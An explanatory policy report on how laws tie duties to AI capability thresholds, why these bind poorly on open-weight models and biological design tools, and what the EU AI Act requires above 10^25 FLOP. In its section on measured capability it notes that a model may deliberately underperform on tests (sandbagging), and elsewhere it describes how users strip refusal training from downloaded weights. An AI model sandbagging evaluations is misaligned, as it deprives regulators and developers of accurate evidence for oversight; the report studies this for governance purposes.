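# Legal duties triggered by AI capability thresholds, and whether they can bind open-weight models

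## What are capability thresholds, open weights and biological design tools?

A capability threshold is a line in a law or policy that is meant to mark how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) model is. Developers of models above the line owe legal duties, which may include testing the model for dangerous abilities, reporting to a regulator, protecting the model from theft or keeping safeguards running. The European Union's AI Act contains one such threshold, some American states have adopted others, and bills in Congress would add more. One danger lawmakers have in mind is that a model could help someone make biological weapons.

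Rules like these are easiest to apply when one company runs a large chatbot on its own servers. They are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Biological design tools are AI models trained mainly on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. The rules are even harder to apply to these tools because research groups publish most of the leading ones.

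### Training, weights and compute

A language model is essentially a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and a procedure adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer stops after trillions of tokens. What the model has learned is then stored in its weights, which are just a file. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

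Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most legal thresholds count it, so it helps to see where the number comes from. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the model puts each weight through about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out the nudges costs about twice as much again, which makes four more.

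Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just below 10^25, the figure above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Training the same model on 18 trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold, though a user would probably struggle to tell the two versions apart.

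Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, uses the same multiplier of 6 in its entry for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gets 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these N counts only that part. Training compute can also be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity that did useful work. Both methods need inputs from the developer. If the developer doesn't publish them, outsiders have to guess, and Epoch AI labels its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) "Speculative".

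Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour using a small fraction of the original computation. By the same formula, training the 100-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 150,000 of what the original training took. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can use it to undo that training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it for something else, and that standard tests often miss the change.

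### Hosted access and downloadable weights

With hosted access, the model stays on its operator's servers and users send requests to it over the internet. With downloadable weights, users have the file. The difference in what the developer controls is large:

| | Hosted access | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Each request, each answer and the account behind them | Download counts at most; nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
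| What it can change | The model, its filters and its refusals, for all users at once | Its next release; earlier copies stay as they were |
| What it can stop | A single answer, one user's account or the whole service | Its own download page and its own hosted service; no copy that someone already has |

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described how releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring, classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse) and user bans all require control over access, so a developer cannot apply them everywhere once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but people can often reverse it easily. Safeguards left AISI's own evaluations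 of recent open models "largely unimpeded".

Cloud companies may hold part of the control that the developer has given up. They download open-weight models and sell hosted access to them, so their customers use the models on servers that an operator can monitor. Epoch AI, for instance, lists versions of the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 that run on the hosting services Fireworks and Together. These hosts can log requests and turn users away, but the developer has no technical means of making them do so. A user who dislikes a host's rules can also rent servers and run the model themselves.

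Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. Open source traditionally means that the code, data and methods are all available, so that others can rebuild the system from scratch. Özcan and colleagues note that many "open" AI releases include the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. The weights matter most for misuse, since a person needs nothing more to run a model and retrain it. Some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms bind anyone in practice, and cite Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it.

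Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and can keep using the same model after its developer retires it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also requires the weights. The legal problem is that the features that produce these benefits also remove the developer's control over the model.

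### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are months behind the frontier, which is too short a lag for a law to concentrate on hosted models and leave open-weight ones for later. The best-documented general estimate comes from Epoch AI, which found in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available, found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days between.

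"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch reshuffled its benchmark data many times to allow for chance, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the reshuffles. Requiring the open model to have the higher score increases the lag from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

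Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may well be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them more to the public tests. The leading closed companies also do not always release their best models, so the real frontier is ahead of the public one.

Training compute does not closely track the gap between open and closed models, which matters for laws that set thresholds in FLOP. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and gives it a score of 148. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 with an estimated eleven times as much compute. That ratio is rough because the GPT-5 compute figure is the speculative one mentioned above, but even if the figure is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 would still have scored nearly as well with much less compute.

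On cyber tasks alone, AISI measured open models as four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older in one 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks. It also declines to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight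 model at its release but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Barry used Epoch's cyber index and AISI used its own tasks, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that the gap has widened again since July. Results also differ by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, in which open models trailed by about seven months.

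The most recent reading, from 3 December 2026, is also the smallest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how long ago a public closed model had first reached each open model's score. The gap was 93 days for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. Any single reading therefore depends on its date, which is a reason to prefer Epoch's daily average even though it is older. Three to seven months seems a fair range for late 2026.

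These measurements cover general and cyber ability. AISI explicitly warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities, including biological ones.

### What a biological design tool does

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) adopts an earlier definition of these tools as systems trained on biological data that can help design new proteins or other biological agents. Their inputs and outputs are usually symbolic representations of biology. AlphaFold2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its three-dimensional shape. RFdiffusion works in roughly the opposite direction, taking requirements for a protein, such as a target it should bind to, and producing the structure of a new one that might meet them. AlphaMissense takes a small change to a human protein and scores how likely it is to cause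 disease. In each case, a scientist still has to make the molecule and test whether the prediction holds.

*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by Halstead, distinguishes the risks of chatbots from those of biological tools. A chatbot that answers biology questions works in text and mostly knows what people have already written down, so the worry is that it might bring a novice closer to what experts can already do. Some biological tools raise a different worry, that they might let experts do something nobody could do before. Moulange and colleagues therefore expected misuse of these tools to come first from well-resourced and competent groups, such as state weapons programmes, and in 2023 they knew of no public record of anyone attempting it. Biological tools also contribute to vaccines, cancer treatment and drug development, and most pose little risk.

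The contrast has weakened because a general-purpose model can now operate a design tool for a user, choosing the program, running it and explaining the output in plain language. Halstead thought such systems were not yet mature enough to empower a novice. But he was writing just after the EU's AI Act passed, well before models could work through exercises like AISI's 32-step network attack, so that judgement needs checking against current systems.

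A few large companies train the leading chatbots, whereas academic laboratories and start-ups in many countries build design tools, often cheaply. Moulange and colleagues put the training cost of one popular protein-folding model at about $10,000. Halstead argues that compute is probably a less reliable guide to risk for such varied tools than for language models. He also reports that users can download and modify the vast majority of cutting-edge biological tools, as is customary in open science. Much of the frontier in design tools is thus already public, while open chatbots trail the closed frontier by some months.

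### The five parts of a threshold duty

Any duty that begins at a capability threshold has five parts: the trigger, the person bound, the act required, the deadline, and the sanction for noncompliance. The trigger is the fact that legally counts as crossing the threshold, such as a compute total, a test result or a regulator's decision.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required developers to report on certain biological models. The duty applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations. According to Halstead's summary, developers had to give details of their development plans and how they managed risk, including their efforts to find dangerous capabilities and protect the model from theft. They had to report during development, and so before any release. The order set no fine of its own and relied for sanctions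 on an older statute, the Defense Production Act. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Separating a duty into these parts is useful because publishing the weights affects some parts more than others. A developer can describe its plans to a government whether or not it later publishes the weights. If the order had instead required the developer to cut off dangerous users, the trigger and the person bound could have been the same, but the required act would have become impossible once the developer published the weights.

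It also helps to compare such duties with an older kind of regulation. A bank needs a licence because of what it is, a firm that takes deposits from the public. The supervisor knows who holds a licence, and the bank's duties last for as long as it stays in that business. A threshold duty follows from what a product can do. One developer may have a single model above the line and a dozen below it, and may owe nothing until the day a training run passes some number. (A law can mix the two approaches, for instance by binding only firms above a certain revenue that also train a model above a certain size.)

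Someone therefore has to measure the model's capabilities, and that measurement can be wrong or disputed, whereas there is rarely any doubt about whether a bank has a licence. The model can also change after release, because anyone with the weights and a modest budget can fine-tune it to do things its developer never saw it do. A bank's customers cannot change its regulatory class in this way. A supervisor can close a bank by withdrawing its licence, but an order against the developer of an open-weight model leaves every downloaded copy working.

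## How can a law tie a duty to what a model can do?

A court cannot look up whether a model is dangerous, so a legislature has to choose a proxy for danger to trigger the duty. Laws and proposals use five such triggers, often in combination.

| Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | When they can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of operations in training | The developer, from records that a regulator or cloud company can check | Before training, as an estimate; exactly, at the end |
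| Measured capability | Results of tests on the model | Whoever runs and interprets the tests | During training at the earliest, more reliably afterwards |
| Designation | Criteria listed in the law, such as test scores and user numbers | A regulator | Once there is a model to examine |
| Thresholds the developer sets | The developer's tests, against levels it wrote itself | The developer | Normally before release |
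| Firm size | Revenue or spending | The firm, from its accounts | Before training |

Four hard cases help show how these triggers can fail. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model cheaply gains much of the large one's skill. A user can make a finished model stronger by giving it more computing at the time of use, for example by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. A company may spend heavily on a large model that turns out weak. Someone may discover a dangerous skill in a model months after its release.

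### Training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a trigger but concede that it is two steps removed from capability and three from risk. Research on scaling laws has found that models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss (prediction error). Lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks, and a model that performs better can do more damage if misused. Each of these correlations is imperfect, so the correlation between compute and risk is weaker than any of them.

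Compute is attractive as a threshold mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it from the planned size of the model and its training data, and has to do so anyway to book the chips. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using an optimistic rental price from 2024. A threshold at either level excludes most universities and small start-ups.

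Whether a model near the threshold crosses it can depend on which training is counted. A recital in the EU's AI Act (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pre-training, the long first run on general data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because later training usually added about 1% and many downstream modifiers repeat it. That share has grown, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates of 10 to 20% of the total. If a model's pre-training used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25. The model is then above the EU's threshold if later training counts and below it if only pre-training does.

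Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether operations count twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and what the law should count if models keep learning after release. Legislators could answer all of these questions, but two American states might adopt the same number, answer differently, and end up covering different models.

Distillation is a bigger problem than any of these definitions. Suppose a large model with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on the text adds only 6 × 10^22. Even if the law counts the computation that produced the text, the small model's total is about a fifth of 10^25 FLOP. That total excludes the computation used to train the large model.

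Some small models are already highly capable despite falling below compute thresholds. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have imposed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI released its o1 models around the same time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller one, o1-mini, almost certainly fell outside the bill's definition, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

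The o1 models also became more capable when they had longer to think, and training compute doesn't include the computing used for that thinking. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a skill that needs 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass needs only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), though, a model at the level of GPT-4 that was given 100,000 times the usual computing might not benefit from most of it. A law could not easily count computing at the time of use toward the threshold, because the total would then depend on what each user did with the model, which the developer cannot know in advance.

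A large but weak model creates the opposite error, because its developer owes duties even though the model poses little risk. The EU lets a provider avoid these duties by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. Under a compute trigger, the late discovery of a dangerous skill does not change the developer's duties. They already applied if the model was above the threshold, and they still do not apply if it was below.

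### How a fixed compute line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. A law with its threshold at 10^26 would then miss models as capable as the ones it was written to cover. After three years the figure would be about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

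The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. With a twofold annual fall, the two-year figure is 2.5 × 10^25, and with a fivefold fall it is 4 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that measured the rate, and no agreement on which measure of performance to hold constant or when in a model's life to measure it. They also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 would imply an even faster fall, but one pair of models and a speculative compute figure are too little evidence to establish a trend.

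A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, because chips get cheaper and training runs get larger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A regulator could therefore be supervising dozens of models that have become ordinary, while small models with the capabilities it worries about fall below the threshold.

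Moving the threshold doesn't fully solve this. Heim and Koessler point out that lowering it keeps pace with capability but covers smaller developers, while raising it exempts them but also exempts more capable models. Different versions of SB 1047 took each approach. A draft from May 2024 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version replaced this test with a requirement that training had cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the draft's test would have widened the definition over time, while the cost condition would have narrowed it.

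A regulator can revise the compute threshold, but it has to do so quickly. American export controls on supercomputers set a threshold in operations per second, which the Clinton administration had to raise repeatedly as ordinary computers overtook it. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little. An American agency that changes a rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a revision that takes two years will set the threshold nine times too high. A statute could instead define the threshold relative to other models, for instance as a tenth of the compute used for the largest model to date. That would avoid repeated rule-making, but the threshold would rise with the largest model, even if smaller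 models were dangerous.

### Measured capability

A law could instead require models to be tested and apply the duty to those that show a given capability. It would then cover a small distilled model that has the capability and exclude a large one that lacks it. However, failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the capability, because the tester may have used the wrong prompts, stopped too early or allowed too little computing power. Test results are therefore a lower bound on capability. Testers can raise that bound by first removing the model's safeguards and training it further, but someone with more skill or money might still get better results.

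Heim and Koessler list other problems with capability tests. Slight changes in the wording of a question can change the score, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. A company can choose tests on which its model will do badly, and a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A law must also say how much computing power testers should use, since a user with a larger budget may get better performance from the model than the test did. A single test before release isn't enough, because someone may discover a new skill in the model later.

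Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can take considerable judgement, even when the threshold is written down and the developer runs the tests itself. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In July 2025, the company released ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a computer terminal and outside data sources for its users. OpenAI wrote in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, but treated it as High to be cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same explanation for the company's next major model.

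AI Lab Watch's commentary *ChatGPT Agent* noted that the system performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, so the scores alone did not require this decision. It also noted that OpenAI was arguing for the first time that a system was safe because of its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) described some of these safeguards, including refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI can run such a review system only while it hosts the model.

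A precautionary decision of this kind is unproblematic in a company policy, but in a statute it matters a great deal whom the uncertainty counts against. If a duty begins when a model *can* help a novice, a developer with OpenAI's evidence can reply that nobody has shown that it can. The same evidence would be enough to trigger a duty that begins when the developer *cannot rule out* such help. The "could reasonably be expected" wording in the SB 1047 draft falls between these two, and would have left a court to decide how much evidence an expectation needs. The choice of wording could affect which models are covered more than the choice of biology test.

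Ball and Ramakrishnan see another problem with making dangerous properties the trigger. A developer that looks hard for dangerous skills may bring duties on itself, so developers can avoid duties by not looking. That is a perverse incentive when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models. A law can reduce the incentive by requiring the tests, but it then needs another trigger to determine who must test.

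### Designation by a regulator

A law can let a regulator decide whether a particular model meets the threshold. The EU's AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, which may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for the decision, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

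In principle, designation handles the hard cases well. The Commission can designate a distilled model despite its low training compute, consider what a model can do when users run it with more compute, and respond when someone discovers a dangerous skill after release. It can also leave a large, weak model alone if no other trigger applies. But it must first notice the model and then have enough evidence to defend its decision. Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that regulators had the expertise to check capability tests themselves.

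Reports from users could supply some of the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, partly because it can reveal risks that a regulator did not think to specify. The report also warns that compliance with other mandatory reporting systems, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines, has sometimes been low. Users who exploit a model's dangerous skill also have no reason to report it, so researchers are a better source of evidence on biological misuse than incident reports.

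The danger of discretion is that developers cannot tell in advance what will trigger a duty. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for a federal law, so its description may be slanted. Even so, written criteria would at least give developers something to contest.

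A law could also apply by default and exempt only what is already known. Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer needs a licence for any chemical missing from the government's list of known substances. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* considers a similar approach to AI, in which a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it well enough. This would suit new and unfamiliar models, but it would miss a capability discovered late, after regulators had decided they understood the model and removed it from the category.

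### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework in which they define capability thresholds and promise stronger security and controls above them, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises. A law can require developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. The legislature then doesn't have to define a dangerous level of biological skill, and developers can revise their own definitions as the science changes.

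Developers can also use measures that would be hard for a regulator to check, such as effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in efficiency. A training run that uses a third of the operations of another, with methods three times as efficient, has the same effective compute. Heim and Koessler advise against writing effective compute into law, because outsiders would need confidential details to verify it and nobody has agreed on a standard way to calculate it. It works well enough inside a company as a signal of when a training run needs another round of tests.

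How a self-set threshold applies to the four hard cases depends on what the developer wrote. The developer may or may not have promised to test small models as thoroughly as large ones, to allow generous computing during tests and to repeat the tests after release. If the law requires only big developers to publish a framework, it may also exempt a firm that distils a small model from someone else's large one.

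The larger weakness is that the developer that sets the threshold can also move it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three top developers have retreated from or sidestepped safety promises within the past two years, and that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risks. If that is right, a developer can comply with a duty to publish and follow a framework by publishing a lenient one. Publication still has some value, since a regulator can compare what the company promised with what it did, and outsiders can see when the promise changes. OpenAI interpreted its own threshold strictly in its 2025 decisions, but a self-set threshold does not require competitors to do the same.

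### Firm size

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies rather than models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of such companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and that legislators find it easier to follow. A company-wide duty can also cover dangers that do not arise from any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

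Under this trigger, a covered company owes duties for its distilled models as well as those trained with a lot of compute, and a skill discovered late already falls under the scheme. The developer of a large but weak model is covered only if the company itself is big. The trigger misses small firms with strong models, which can distil or fine-tune an existing model for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. Open weights make this easier because someone else has already paid for the expensive training.

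Many proposals add a financial threshold, such as developer revenue, to the compute threshold. If a model must meet both to be covered, the revenue threshold can only remove models from coverage. It exempts a large model trained by a small firm, and it cannot bring in a distilled model that falls below the compute threshold. If meeting either threshold is enough, the law covers more models, including harmless ones from rich companies.

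Money is also an unsettled measure. The Institute for Law & AI's paper assumed that a model above 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million, so SB 1047's cost condition would at first exclude no model above that line. On Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million, the condition would have excluded a model just above the line from the start. They also cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the condition would gradually exclude more large models. A condition based on a firm's total spending avoids this drift, because a firm that spends $1 billion remains covered however much computing that buys.

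### Compute first, tests second

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly want them as a first filter. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer can drop precautions that prove unnecessary. They compare this with American environmental practice, in which officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they order a full risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise gives compute and capability thresholds different roles and says that one cannot replace the other.

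The critics doubt that compute works well enough even for this. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role a threshold can play. Ansari argues that compute remains a useful pre-screen but cannot govern what happens after training.

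The two-stage scheme works well for large but weak models, because the tests exempt those that the compute filter caught by mistake. But it misses capable models below the compute threshold, because their developers never have to run the tests. Heim and Koessler thought this tolerable because they expected improvements after pre-training to be incremental and any shift away from pre-training to be gradual. They were writing shortly before o1 appeared, and the case for relying on compute alone at the first stage is weaker now. A law needs another way to cover small, capable models. Designation is the most plausible way, and a duty to test that extends below the compute threshold is an alternative.

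No law in force seems to rely on measured capability alone. American state laws first set a threshold for training compute, usually 10^26 operations. President Biden's rescinded executive order did include a broad definition based on capability, which covered models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards. But the order's reporting duties depended on a compute threshold until the Department of Commerce could write more detailed criteria.

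The EU's AI Act comes closest to tying a duty to what a model can do, because its formal test is whether the model has high-impact capabilities. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does, and a model below that figure can still qualify through tests or designation. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a standard that moves with the frontier. On that reading, an open-weight model that trails the frontier by several months could have a dangerous skill and still not meet the capability test.

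## What does the EU AI Act require of models above its threshold?

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and respect copyright, although open-source developers can skip most of the documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a systemic-risk model, and publishing the weights does not change that classification.

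The Act's first revision, a package of amendments from July 2026 called the Digital Omnibus, changed other parts of the Act but not the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, gives the same figure as before. Articles 52, 53 and 93, which cover notice, the basic duties and recalls, are also unamended.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

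The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Most models trained only on biological data do not meet this test. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

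Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission, like Heim and Koessler, reads "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. This makes it hard to cover a less advanced model with one dangerous skill, and the Act makes it harder by defining systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

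Training compute triggers a provider's duty to notify the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must do so within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep tracking its compute use, because later training can take the model over the threshold.

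When notifying the European Commission, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and wants actual or forecast benchmark results. It does not accept safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, as a reason to remove the model from the systemic-risk class. That is a sensible rule for open-weight models, whose users can remove the refusals. The systemic-risk duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. If the facts behind that decision change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

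A provider could use this exception for an open-weight model that trails the best closed models. Suppose it trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP when the best closed models have used ten times as much and score clearly higher. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission has said it will consider how far above the threshold a model is. Nobody has specified how far behind a model must be to qualify. The argument looks weak for the best open models, which trail closed ones by only three to seven months, but it gets stronger for each open model as closed models improve.

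The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, sometimes at the prompting of its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which it can amend. The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, its duties instead date from when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine it for the failure.

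The Commission can designate a model only if it finds capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model with one dangerous biological skill might not qualify on capability. It might qualify on impact if enough people use it, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot reliably count its users.

### What counts towards 10^25

The guidelines answer several of the definitional questions that make compute thresholds hard to apply. As a general rule, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that the developer later discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. A developer that builds on existing weights must also count the compute used to train those weights.

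Developers need not count compute used for safety testing, for research that only taught their staff something, or for generating publicly accessible synthetic data. They can also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, so the Commission has knowingly left the distillation gap open. In the earlier example of a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's text, the total falls to 6 × 10^22 FLOP if the text is public, which is below even the 10^23 line for general-purpose models. The Commission can still treat such a model as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks, but the provider wouldn't learn that from the compute figure.

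The estimate can also be off by up to 30%. A provider that calculates 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold without knowing it. An allowance this large is probably unavoidable for estimates that developers make before training, but it makes it unclear whether a model with an estimate just below the threshold has crossed it.

### The basic duties and the open-source exemption

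The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Those based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary still apply, because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train them.

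The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. It covers only paperwork, on the theory that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent. That theory doesn't extend to the heavier duties, because letting anyone inspect a dangerous model doesn't make it safer. An open-weight developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP therefore takes on the systemic-risk duties and, at the same time, loses its exemption from the two documentation duties.

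Many models below the threshold that people call open would not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a company to get a separate licence once its monthly users exceed some number. The developer may not charge for the model, even indirectly, such as by offering it only on the developer's own website with advertisements, but may sell optional support.

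The definition is also looser than the traditional one because a developer can keep its training data and code private and still qualify. The developer may also check who its users are, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The licence may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the restriction is proportionate and objective, so a developer could forbid weapons work without losing the exemption.

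### The four systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the duties above the threshold in four short clauses. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model. It must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Finally, it must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

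The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains most of the detail missing from these clauses about which tests to run and how much risk is too much. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only systemic-risk models. Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission may reduce a fine for a provider that has kept its commitments under the Code.

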